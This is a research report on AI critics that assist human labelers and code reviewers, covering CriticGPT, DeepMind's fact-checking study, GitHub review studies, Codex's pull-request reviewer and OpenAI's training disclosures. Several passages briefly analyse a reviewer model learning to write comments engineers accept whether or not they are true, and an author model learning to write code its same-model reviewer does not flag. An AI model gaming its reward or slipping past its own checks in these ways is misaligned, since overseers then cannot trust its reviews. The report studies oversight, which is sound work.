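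*Bias in the Loop* used a task with right answers, reading carbon-dioxide emissions from tables in company reports. Its 2,784 participants checked figures that supposedly came from an AI system. Those who had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag errors. OpenAI's contractors showed a similar pattern, editing CriticGPT's comments less often than they deleted them. Participants who were skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably, and a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them.

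### Evidence with and without a verdict

The most direct comparison of ways to show help comes from Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowdworkers whether sentences from answers by the company's Gemini model were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had labeled all 1,918 sentences in advance. The assistant was another model, which worked in five steps:

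1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for support or contradiction.
3. Select word-for-word quotations as evidence.
4. Explain whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. Give a verdict on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and used the majority verdict. They measured the model's confidence as the share of valid runs that matched that verdict. Across all the sentences, the model was right 87.7 percent of the time and individual raters 75.1 percent. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or less, the model was right 60.5 percent of the time, while the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3 percent.

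Jain and colleagues then divided a fresh round of raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different part or arrangement of the model's output. These are the results for three of the groups on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Model's verdict was right | Model's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
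| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45 percent is calculated from the other two figures in its row and the model's accuracy on these sentences. The full explanation helped raters most when the model was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Raters also over-relied on the model when they saw only a verdict and a confidence score. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy when the model was wrong, but not significantly. Evidence alone was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy when the model was right without reducing it when the model was wrong.

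At the rates in the table, showing the model's reasoning and verdict raises average accuracy whenever the model is right more than about 53 percent of the time. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore often approve a display that leads people to repeat the model's mistakes. When the model is right much more often than that, people who see its verdict may be more accurate than unaided people but less accurate than the model.

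The benefit of evidence is less certain than the harm from verdicts. The improvement from 67.3 to 73.3 percent had a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group. If none of the nine kinds of help worked and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 19 percent chance of at least one p-value that low.

In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the low-confidence sentences had risen to 74.1 percent. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, reduced it to 70.0 percent. OpenAI's contractors, who have years of programming experience, may be more like these practiced raters than the earlier ones. In a separate test, raters still over-relied on the full explanation when they were paid a bonus for accuracy.

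One group saw two complete explanations, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Unlike raters who saw a single explanation and verdict, they did not over-rely on the model, but they also gained nothing when the model was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9 percent. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the explanations because there was so much to read, and the model had not been trained to argue both sides.

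### Several candidate answers

If a single verdict misleads people, showing them alternatives might encourage them to think. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this with more than 420 crowdworkers, using questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. For each question, some raters saw the two most likely answers according to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with a short explanation of each.

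The researchers reserved this help for questions on which the model had little confidence. On 122 of these, the raters' majority answer was right 28.4 percent of the time without help and 38.3 percent with it, about the same as the model's 37.7 percent. Most of the gain came from questions the model answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Raters tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

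Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, changed the display to discourage this. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet in random order, without confidence scores. Other raters worked through questions that Google's Gemini had broken into smaller parts. Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on one large set of questions it filled in 96 percent of them, so most raters were reviewing a pre-filled draft.

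The study covered 3,957 items, including tests of whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying, and 416 people took part. Three raters judged each item under each condition, and the most common answer counted. The figures for items the models got right come from a calculation based on the paper's other results:

| | Unaided | With Sonnet's candidates | Unaided | With Gemini's subtasks |
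|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy changed by at most two points, but people corrected the models far less often. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of all items without help, and on about 7 percent when people saw Sonnet's candidate answers. Listing the right answer among the candidates helped little when the model ranked a wrong one first. In one lie-detection test, raters who chose a listed answer in these cases picked the right one only 11 percent of the time.

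Unaided raters recognized 89.7 percent of one set of detailed unsafe plans. That fell to 81.2 percent with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9 percent with Gemini's subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose. The assistance therefore led raters to miss more dangers but raise fewer false alarms, the opposite of CriticGPT's effect. A likely reason is that CriticGPT only reports problems, whereas a model that gives answers can also label a plan safe.

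Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of raters may account for part of the change. The assistants also could not search the web, which probably made their suggestions worse on factual questions. On one set of factual questions, accuracy was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's candidates than without help.

The two studies conflict on whether wrong suggestions from the model reduce people's accuracy. Shi and colleagues found a large drop, while Xu and colleagues found none. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Xu and colleagues gave help only on questions that most people got wrong without it, so wrong suggestions could turn few correct answers into incorrect ones. Shi and colleagues also included questions on which the model was confidently wrong and people had a reasonable chance of being right.

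### Splitting the cases between people and models

People can also contribute without seeing the model's answer. In the DeepMind study, the model judged the sentences it was confident about and unaided people judged the rest. This raised accuracy to 89.3 percent, compared with 87.7 percent for the model alone. When people saw evidence for their share of the sentences, accuracy reached 91.3 percent. People who judged every sentence with the model's help were more accurate than unaided people but never more accurate than the model.

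Some of the increase from 89.3 to 91.3 percent may be due to practice, because the raters who saw evidence could include people from earlier rounds. In the final round, splitting the cases gave 90.3 percent with unaided raters, 90.5 percent when raters saw evidence, and only 88.9 percent when they also saw the reasoning, verdict and confidence. So on this task, choosing who should judge each sentence mattered more than giving raters help. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cutoff on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which makes the benefit of splitting look somewhat larger than it would on new sentences.

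The later studies found almost no benefit, even though Rishub Jain, the DeepMind study's first author, also led both of them:

| Study | Model alone | Best result from splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, first round, unaided raters | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | 65.3% (Sonnet) | 0.3 points below the better of person and model, on average |

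Xu and colleagues estimated that their study had only a 5.4 percent chance of detecting an improvement as small as the one they saw, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit. The result from Shi and colleagues is more discouraging because it is an average over 260 combinations of datasets and methods, and for each combination they counted only the rule that did best on the test items.

People and models made different mistakes in that study. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0 percent of the items, almost 13 points more than Sonnet alone. But it was hard to tell when the model was wrong. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the model's confidence on deception tasks was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. DeepMind's model was much better at this, probably because it had one narrow task, could search the web,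 and derived its confidence from dozens of runs.

In OpenAI's audit of "flawless" answers, CriticGPT also determined which ones contractors rechecked. Any error that both CriticGPT and the first contractor had missed therefore stayed in the training data.

### Reviewing code from a model's draft

The trial most like OpenAI's team experiment involved 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in six small projects, each with a Java and a Python version. The developers reviewed these programs under three conditions. In the first, they started from scratch. In the second, they started from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit, cut or extend. In the third, they started from a review that identified every planted problem, which the researchers had written themselves but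 told the developers was automatic.

On average, developers kept 89 percent of the problems GPT-4 reported. They found more low-severity problems than developers who started from scratch, but no more high-severity ones. They also concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had commented on, whereas developers without a draft commented on many different places. These results support the explanation that OpenAI's teams found no more bugs than CriticGPT alone because a draft makes people stop searching.

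The high rate of acceptance is harder to interpret. Keeping a comment shows that the developer thought it was valid, but a developer would also keep a convincing false alarm. The rate may be high because the draft was good. Even with the perfect review, developers took as long as those with no draft, partly because they checked each comment against the code instead of accepting it on trust.

The finding about severe problems is weaker than it sounds, because there were only 24 reviews under each condition and most of the planted problems concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code or poor documentation. By the paper's percentages, about 14 of the 48 planted problems were functional defects. Two developers reviewed each program under each condition, which gives roughly 28 chances per condition to catch one, so the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The draft also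 came from a general-purpose model with a one-sentence prompt, while OpenAI's contractors had a trained critic.

Even so, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* is still commonly cited as a warning against trusting model-written reviews too much. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests newer review agents on bug detection, cites the same findings for this reason. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which reviews took longer when reviewers could see patches a model had written in response to their comments. Engineers said they felt responsible for checking the patches. In a second trial, the patches were collapsed by default for reviewers, and the slowdown disappeared. Neither result shows how many defects reviewers missed.

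Developers' preferences don't resolve the question either. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two tools at the Swedish company WirelessCar. One showed a complete model-written review at the start, and the other answered questions when developers asked. Developers generally preferred the complete review, though less so for some kinds of change and when they knew the code well. But showing a complete review at the start narrowed developers' attention in the trial by Tufano and colleagues.

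### Choosing how to show a critique

No experiment has compared these four kinds of AI assistance on the same task: a pre-filled draft, an optional critique, evidence without a verdict, and a critique shown after the person has made their own judgment. Of the four, the pre-filled draft has the worst record. It narrowed where developers looked, produced the most unanimous agreement with GPT-4's labels, and was associated with far fewer corrections of Gemini's errors. It also lets a rater accept a comment by doing nothing.

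Showing critiques beside the answer, where labelers had to choose to adopt them, worked better in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues. Labelers found many more planted flaws without becoming less precise. However, they edited only 15 percent of the critiques they adopted, and nobody tested the same critiques as pre-filled drafts. The improvement may be due more to the task than to the extra click needed to adopt a critique, because labelers can check a critique of a summary by reading the text. In the vaccine study, moving suggestions out of the form did little to reduce their influence.

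Giving raters evidence without a verdict is the approach best supported by a direct comparison, at least for avoiding over-reliance. For code, the equivalent would be a test the contractor can run. A critic could supply the path "/safedir_private/salaries.txt" and show that the "/safedir" function opens it, instead of writing that the function is insecure. The contractor would then decide whether this breaks the user's rule. Shi and colleagues similarly recommend that assistants for harder tasks produce evidence, tests or small checkable subtasks. A test is less useful for a complaint about which library name to prefer, and someone still has to check that the test is fair.

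The remaining option is to show the critique only after the rater has recorded a judgment. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* worked this way, but the study had no comparison group that saw the model's answers first. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance on AI advice. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues still listed the idea as something to test. With a critic, this method would also record what each contractor had found alone, which OpenAI's team experiment did not do. Researchers could then count how many real bugs the critique helped contractors find and how many correct judgments it led them to change.

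*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues that people who judge without seeing the model's scores get no support. It proposes that experts first list what a good answer must contain and that a model then check many answers against the list. For example, a programmer could list the paths a file-opening function must refuse. This protects the expert's judgment from anchoring, but it can't reveal a requirement the expert forgot, which a critic is supposed to catch. The tool is a prototype, so its effect on missed and false errors is unknown.

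Any of these designs would probably take more labor than "assistance" suggests. DeepMind's raters took longer with every kind of help, and Tufano's developers saved no time even with a perfect review. Labelers with critiques of summaries took slightly longer because they wrote more. A company that adopts a critic to improve its labels should therefore expect to pay contractors for the time they spend checking. If its goal is to collect labels faster, it gives them a reason to skip that checking.

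## What deployed code reviewers show

OpenAI has deployed a later code critic that software engineers, rather than contractors, use daily. It is part of Codex, the company's coding agent, and reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that someone normally has to approve. Maja Trębacz, who had co-written the CriticGPT paper a year and a half earlier, described the reviewer with colleagues in December 2025.

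These engineers are better placed to judge a comment than OpenAI's contractors were. They usually wrote or requested the change, they know what it is for, and they will have to fix it if it fails. Contractors had no further responsibility for an answer after rating it. A reviewer could therefore help engineers a great deal without making contractors' labels more accurate.

### From one block of code to a whole project

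CriticGPT read a user's request and one block of code but couldn't run anything. The Codex reviewer reasons before it comments, can open any file in the project's repository, and can run the code to check for suspected problems.

Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gives an example of a bug that nobody could find from the changed lines alone. One part of Codex sends a notification named `rawResponseItem/completed`. If an engineer renames it `rawResponseItem/done` while tidying up the code, the program still compiles and the new name looks just as reasonable. But another service, Codex Cloud, listens for the old name and stops receiving the notification. To catch this, a reviewer has to search for whatever depends on the name, or already know about it.

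Trębacz and colleagues tested how much it helps a reviewer to have the repository and be able to run code. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved it further. They published these results only as charts, and part of the evidence comes from people who rated comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, which even experienced engineers found hard. The direction of the result is still plausible, because a reviewer with more information can improve both precision and recall, whereas CriticGPT's length bonus could only trade one against the other.

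Engineers know some of the missing information but haven't written it down. Since July 2026, teams have been able to put their own review rules in a file in the repository, such as a ban on renaming those notifications. OpenAI tested this on changes that broke a known rule and on harmless changes that resembled them. With the rules, Codex reported 98 percent of the violations it was supposed to find, compared with 58.3 percent in the baseline. A reviewer can hardly enforce a rule it has never seen, so the 98 percent mostly shows that Codex uses the rules it is given. Srikanth gives no false alarm rate, though he reports that broadly worded rules easily produced unhelpful comments.

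### When a comment is worth an engineer's time

OpenAI chose somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision. Trębacz and colleagues argued that a slow or noisy reviewer protects nobody because engineers will bypass it. Their formula for a comment's value weighs the time it is likely to save against the time lost to checking and to false alarms.

Suppose that catching a bug now saves 120 minutes later, checking the comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 15. If the comment has a probability *p* of being right, its value in minutes is

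120*p* − 10 − 15(1 − *p*) = 135*p* − 25.

The value is positive when *p* exceeds 25/135, or about 19 percent. If the bug would take up only 10 minutes later, the value is 25*p* − 25, so even a comment that is certain to be right saves no time overall.

The time it takes to check a comment matters just as much. If checking takes an hour, as it sometimes did for Trębacz with comments on her own code, the same 120-minute bug is worth reporting only above 56 percent confidence. A reviewer that follows the formula is therefore most likely to leave out the bugs that are hardest to confirm, which are often the ones people miss.

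For very serious bugs, the formula instead favors showing warnings that are probably wrong. If a security hole would waste 50 hours, a warning is worth showing at a confidence of less than 1 percent. An engineer who received every such warning would check about 120 of them to find one real hole, and would presumably stop reading long before that. The formula values each comment separately, so it accounts for this loss of trust only if the penalty for a false alarm includes the harm from real warnings that engineers later ignore. It also assigns a value of zero to making no comment, however serious the bug that the reviewer missed.

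### What OpenAI's figures count

| What OpenAI reported | Figure | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Internal requests that Codex reviewed | 100% | All pull requests in OpenAI's own repositories |
| External requests that Codex reviewed | Over 100,000 a day | A count, as of October 2025 |
| Codex-written requests that drew a comment | 36% | Requests that Codex's cloud version wrote entirely |
| Comments that led to a code change | 46% | Comments on those Codex-written requests |
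| Comments that led to a code change | 53% | Comments on human-written requests |
| Positive reactions | Over 80% | Reactions to comments, not comments |

If each commented request had drawn one comment, about 17 in every 100 Codex-written requests would have changed after review. Trębacz and colleagues also report that, overall, authors addressed 52.7 percent of comments with a code change. If that figure covers the same comments as the table, most of those comments must have been on human-written code.

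A change after a comment doesn't prove that the author fixed the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) follows one complaint through several versions of a program. A reviewer notices that `parse_quantity('-3')` returns −3, although the function should reject zero and negative numbers. The code's author first reformats the line, which doesn't change its behavior, and then adds a check that rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A later version rejects both, but an edit to a different function then lets zero through again.

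Alenezi simulated 441 such complaints in small Python programs. A rule that treated a complaint as resolved once the line it referred to had changed was wrong about 72.9 percent of the versions that still had the problem. The simulation can't show how often the rule fails on real projects.

In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) checked 100 real comments by hand, 50 from AI tools that comment on specific lines and 50 from people, all on files that someone later changed. The later changes fixed at least part of the problem for 36 percent of the AI comments and 80 percent of the human ones. Trębacz and colleagues don't explain how they matched changes to comments, so readers can't tell how much of the 46 or 53 percent is coincidence.

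Even when an author changes code in response to a comment, the comment may have been wrong. The author may make a harmless edit because it takes less time than arguing. At OpenAI, authors often made the change with Codex's help, so in some cases the same model may have written both the comment and the fix, with little human judgment involved.

Reactions are even weaker evidence, because few people leave them. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that developers at Google gave explicit feedback on about 10 percent of an automated reviewer's comments, while an estimated 40 percent of the comments led to a fix. If OpenAI's users react as rarely, "over 80 percent positive" means that roughly one comment in twelve got a thumbs-up. Quick reactions can also be wrong, as Trębacz's first impressions of some comments were.

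Trębacz thinks deployment could provide further training signals for the reviewer. Filan's general objection to critics would then apply, because a model rewarded when engineers accept its comments would learn to write comments they accept, whether or not those comments are true.

### How developers on GitHub treat AI comments

Independent researchers have studied AI comments on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. They report success rates from about 1 to 73 percent, largely because they counted different things. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) counted discussions that a project member had marked as resolved. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) classified developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a widely used review tool. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026)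 used a stricter test and counted only replacement code that remained in the version the project accepted. Sun and colleagues used language models to judge whether later changes had dealt with each problem.

| Study | AI reviewer | What counted as success | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | Copilot | Marked as resolved | 72.9% of 45,668 | Not measured |
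| Cynthia and colleagues | Codex | Marked as resolved | 54.8% of 2,267 | Not measured |
| Lin and colleagues | CodeRabbit | Accepted by the developer | 36.4% of 31,073 | Not measured |
| Zhong and colleagues | 16 AI reviewers | Suggested code merged | 16.6% of 88,011 | 56.5% of 25,673 |
| Sun and colleagues | Four older tools | Problem at least partly addressed | 0.9–19.2%, depending on the tool | 60% of 1,166 |

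Developers leave about four in ten human comments without the response these researchers looked for, so a rate near 50 percent isn't necessarily poor. But in studies that measured both, human comments got that response far more often than AI comments. The tools that Sun and colleagues studied are old, and mostly sent the changed lines to a general-purpose model. Zhong and colleagues included agents up to November 2025 and still found a gap of 40 percentage points.

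Adoption rates exclude good comments as well as bad ones. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had discussed but not adopted. In 28.7 percent of these cases, the suggestion was wrong or would have broken the code. In another 24.0 percent, the developer had fixed the problem differently, so the AI had presumably identified it correctly. In 11.2 percent, someone claimed to have made the fix, but the researchers found no matching change.

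"Resolved" labels are an equally imprecise measure of whether developers accepted a comment. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that nobody had marked as resolved. Developers had accepted the comment in 114 of them, explained that the code was meant to work that way in 112, and said the suggestion was incorrect in 67.

Developers rejected 56.3 percent of the CodeRabbit comments they answered, but fewer than one in ten of the 332,693 comments Lin and colleagues started with had a reply. The rejection rate among all comments may be lower, because a developer who agrees can simply fix the code, whereas one who disagrees has more reason to write back. Developers dismissed 35.8 percent of the comments about faulty behavior as invalid, compared with 25.1 percent of those about how easy the code is to maintain. Invalid comments included false alarms, repetitions and complaints outside the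 scope of the change. CodeRabbit was therefore less reliable on faulty behavior, the kind of problem OpenAI built CriticGPT to find.

Codex has a lower rate than Copilot partly because it comments on different things. Nearly 89 percent of its resolved comments concerned functional defects, compared with 18 percent of Copilot's. Across all the AI reviewers, developers found about 67 percent of comments on functional problems useful, compared with 74 percent of those on documentation, style and structure (calculated from the published counts). That difference is too small to explain the whole 18-point gap between Codex and Copilot. Incorrect suggestions also made up a larger share of unresolved discussions for Codex (12 of 58) than for Copilot (36 of 257), though the Codex figure is based on only 12 cases.

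Developers found comments useful more often when they included replacement code to apply directly (75.5 percent) than when they didn't (64.6 percent). The replacement code may make a comment more convincing or more specific, but it also makes agreeing with the comment easier than checking it.

A tool can annoy developers even when they resolve most of its comments. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at one company resolved 73.8 percent of an AI tool's comments. One developer complained that every fix triggered another review and that the later comments were often redundant.

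### Missed bugs and over-reliance

These rates don't include the bugs a reviewer misses. If a program has 100 bugs, and the reviewer comments on only the ten most obvious and the developers fix all ten, then every comment was acted on but the reviewer's recall is 10 percent. Codex made no comment on 64 percent of the pull requests it had written itself. Some of those presumably contained bugs, but the figures don't separate them from the clean ones.

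OpenAI measured recall on bugs from its own software that an earlier reviewer model had found and people had confirmed. Trębacz and colleagues varied how much reasoning GPT-5.1-Codex could do before commenting. Even when it used a small fraction of the computation spent on writing the code, it found a large share of the severe bugs. More reasoning mainly reduced false alarms. The result supports the idea that checking code can take less computation than writing it, but only for bugs that an OpenAI model had already caught. The test set can't include bugs that these models always overlook, just as CriticGPT's detected bugs excluded any that no contractor had noticed.

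According to OpenAI, engineers at Datadog, which makes monitoring software, reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and ran Codex on each. Those changes had reached live systems despite the checks then in place, so they are a good sample of the mistakes a team most needs help catching. The test measures Codex's recall on serious failures, but not how many false alarms it would raise on the thousands of changes that caused no trouble.

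A reviewer's misses do more damage when people stop checking the code themselves. Trębacz and colleagues wrote that teams "could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety". In a talk published a day earlier, Trębacz said OpenAI had already begun to see people rely on the reviewer for verification. She didn't think the problem was prominent yet, judging by how many issues still got through. OpenAI also reports, without giving numbers, that fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix. The models that write much of the code were improving over the same period, so the reviewer may account for only part of the decrease.

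Pressure to rely on Codex's reviews has probably grown since. The weekly number of pull requests at OpenAI more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and July 2026, and Srikanth acknowledges that reviewers have less time for each change when more arrive. He still describes Codex as "an additional reviewer", with tests and required approvals as the firm barriers. But how much protection an approval gives depends on how carefully the reviewer read the change.

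Outside OpenAI, there are signs that human comments are disappearing. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Qodo, which sells AI review tools, in which 80 percent of pull requests received no human comment when AI review was switched on. The figure doesn't distinguish people who read the change and had nothing to add from people who never read it.

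Chowdhury and colleagues studied pull requests written by coding agents. Projects merged 127 of the 281 requests reviewed only by AI tools (45.2 percent) and 804 of the 1,176 reviewed only by people (68.4 percent). They attribute much of the difference to noisy AI feedback, but they measured noise only in 98 AI-reviewed requests that projects had closed without merging, so they can't show that the merged ones had better comments. A simpler explanation is that maintainers don't review changes that don't interest them, which leaves only the automatic reviewer.

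### When the reviewer is also the author

Codex writes many of the pull requests it reviews, using the same underlying model for both tasks. This could help, because the reviewer should have the same knowledge as the author. Leike relied on that when he hoped that one copy of a model would report a flaw that another had planted. But if the author is wrong about how a library works, the reviewer may make the same mistake. Training might also teach the author to write code that its reviewer doesn't flag, a risk that Trębacz raised in her talk. CriticGPT and ChatGPT were closely related too, but people had inserted many of the bugs that CriticGPT learned from, so at least some of its examples were errors that didn't come from a related model.

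Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean way to measure this. Instead, they compare how often the reviewer finds something worth fixing in Codex-written and human-written requests, and they conclude that it remains "similarly effective" on both. The 46 and 53 percent figures are weak support for that conclusion. A shared blind spot produces no comment, so it can't lower the share of comments that authors act on. It could lower the share of requests that draw a comment, but OpenAI published that share only for Codex-written requests (36 percent), so the two can't be compared.

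The test on known bugs is less reassuring. The reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its performance on Codex-written code fell faster when it had less room to reason. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the bugs in the two kinds of code may differ in difficulty, but the same pattern would also appear if the reviewer tended to miss the mistakes that Codex tends to make.

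In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found 248,641 public pull requests that one AI product had written and the same or another AI product had reviewed. Codex reviewed a little over half of the Codex-written requests in this set. It left an average of 0.89 comments on its own requests and 0.91 on those from other AI products. Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q left about 60 percent more comments on their own requests than on those from other products.

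So these reviewers don't appear to approve their own work without scrutiny. But the requests differ in size, language and project, and nobody knows how many bugs each group contained. An equal number of comments could mean that the reviews were equally careful and the code equally good, or that the reviewer commented on minor points and missed the errors it shares with the code's author. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose planting known bugs in realistic requests and comparing reviewers that run on the same model as the author, a related model and an unrelated one. The comparison would have to be between models rather than products, since products with different names may run on the same model.

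## What the public record says about critics in OpenAI's labeling

OpenAI has published figures on how software engineers use its code reviewer. It has disclosed much less about the use it announced first, helping the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. The evidence on that use comes from a 2024 plan, a few later remarks, OpenAI's disclosures about training, and press reports about contractors. A plan shows what a company intended and a statement of use shows what it says it did, but only a measured result can show whether the practice worked. Press reports can reveal practices that a company hasn't described, but they often rely on a few people or documents.

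### The 2024 plan

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it wrote that it was "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT‑like models into our RLHF labeling pipeline", which would give its trainers "explicit AI assistance". The company planned to scale the work further and put it into practice.

This is a plan, although some work on it had started. "Beginning the work" could mean anything from writing software to showing critiques to the first contractors. "CriticGPT-like" could also describe a different model, so OpenAI could have carried out the plan without using CriticGPT itself. The announcement gives no completion date and doesn't specify which tasks would come with critiques or what share of labels the critiques would affect.

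Contractors had already worked with model-written critiques by then, but for research. The audit of "flawless" answers came closest to the plan because it dealt with ratings in ChatGPT's own training data. Its measured result concerns labels that contractors had already recorded, so it doesn't show that critics became a routine part of recording new ones.

OpenAI also acknowledged that if a task or an answer is extremely complex, even an expert with a model's help may not be able to evaluate it correctly. A critic is therefore most useful for answers that are a little too hard for the contractor to evaluate alone, and that range shifts as ChatGPT improves.

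### The December 2025 statement

Seventeen months later, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that earlier research such as CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Maja Trębacz was one of the two people who wrote the 2024 announcement, so she was well placed to know what had happened to the model.

The sentence comes from a passage about reviewing changes to whole software projects, which then lists what the Codex reviewer adds: reasoning, tools, repository access, and targets for precision and speed. Several of these matter less in labeling, so CriticGPT could have been useful to contractors even if it was unsuitable for engineers. A contractor who spends 50 minutes on a program can wait for a critique, and a single block of code from a ChatGPT answer usually has no repository to search.

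However, Trębacz and colleagues didn't limit the statement to code review. OpenAI had promised in its 2024 announcement to put the work "into practice", and a reader who takes the later statement at face value would conclude that OpenAI never did so with CriticGPT.

Even read broadly, the sentence covers only the 2024 model and similar research. OpenAI could have tried CriticGPT in labeling and stopped, or given contractors a later critic. The sentence is best treated as a statement of non-use with unclear scope, but it is still the most direct evidence about what happened after the plan.

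In the same article, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that using the new reviewer inside OpenAI had "exposed evaluation inconsistencies in our previous trusted datasets". So a later critic led OpenAI to find faults in data it had trusted, much as CriticGPT had in the audit. The article gives no numbers for this. The remark also appears to concern data for testing models, and the article doesn't connect it to contractors' ratings.

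### What OpenAI discloses about training

OpenAI usually publishes a system card with each major model, a document that describes the model's training, safety tests and safeguards. If critics had become a standard part of labeling, the training section would be a natural place to mention them.

Eight months after the plan, OpenAI (2025) wrote in its system card for GPT-4.5 that it had combined "new supervision techniques" with RLHF and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers. The two older methods were similar to those used for GPT-4o. The new techniques could include giving raters a critic, but the phrase could also refer to many other methods. The statement does show that OpenAI still used RLHF.

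OpenAI's cards for the later models GPT-5, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.6 all list "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among the sources of training data. The paragraph on training data in each card doesn't mention critiques, but it also doesn't mention how trainers compare answers or what instructions they follow. It lists where the data came from, and a critic would be a detail of how people produced some of it.

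The phrase does not appear in the training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3. That section mentions neither human trainers nor critiques. However, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated one day earlier, shows that people still contributed to the training data. It lists human-generated text and states that "OpenAI and our vendors create data" to improve the models, and that experienced professionals helped create examples of real-world knowledge work.

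The training section therefore left out a human contribution that OpenAI disclosed elsewhere the same week. Since the section omitted the trainers, it could easily have omitted the tools they use, so the absence of critics is very weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't use them.

The public summary doesn't mention critiques shown to raters either, which is unsurprising given its format. It is a form for the European Union's AI Act that describes the content that went into the model, with headings for public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and other sources. If a contractor reads a critique of two programs and records a preference for the second, the preference enters the training data, but the critique may not. OpenAI could then fill in every heading correctly without mentioning the critique.

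Under the heading for synthetic data, OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources, along with specialized models that may generate examples for coding, safety and evaluation. This heading could cover critiques if OpenAI also trained on their text, but the description would also fit practice problems or sample answers.

In the Astra card, OpenAI also attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of its pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". That phrase could refer to better instructions for contractors, giving contractors critics, or better automated graders. The documents describe GPT-6 Astra as of early September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17, so the documents aren't evidence about how OpenAI trained its newest models.

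### What reporters learned from contractors

Press reports show that people were still rating ChatGPT's answers two years after the plan. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by 404 Media on September 14, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading real users' conversations and rating and critiquing ChatGPT's replies. Internal documents showed that part of the work was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree with users) and to stop it from presenting itself as humanlike.

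A critic would have a harder job with sycophancy than with code. A contractor can check a reported bug by running the program, but has no such test for whether a reply is too flattering. If a critic wrongly called a kind reply sycophantic, contractors could rely only on their own judgment to catch the error, and such judgments shifted easily in the experiments on suggested labels.

Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) described the rules for contractors. One internal document indicated that projects can include more than ten thousand people. Another barred reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work, from using AI "to review, write feedback, or write comments". The ban also covers the writing aid Grammarly and AI translation.

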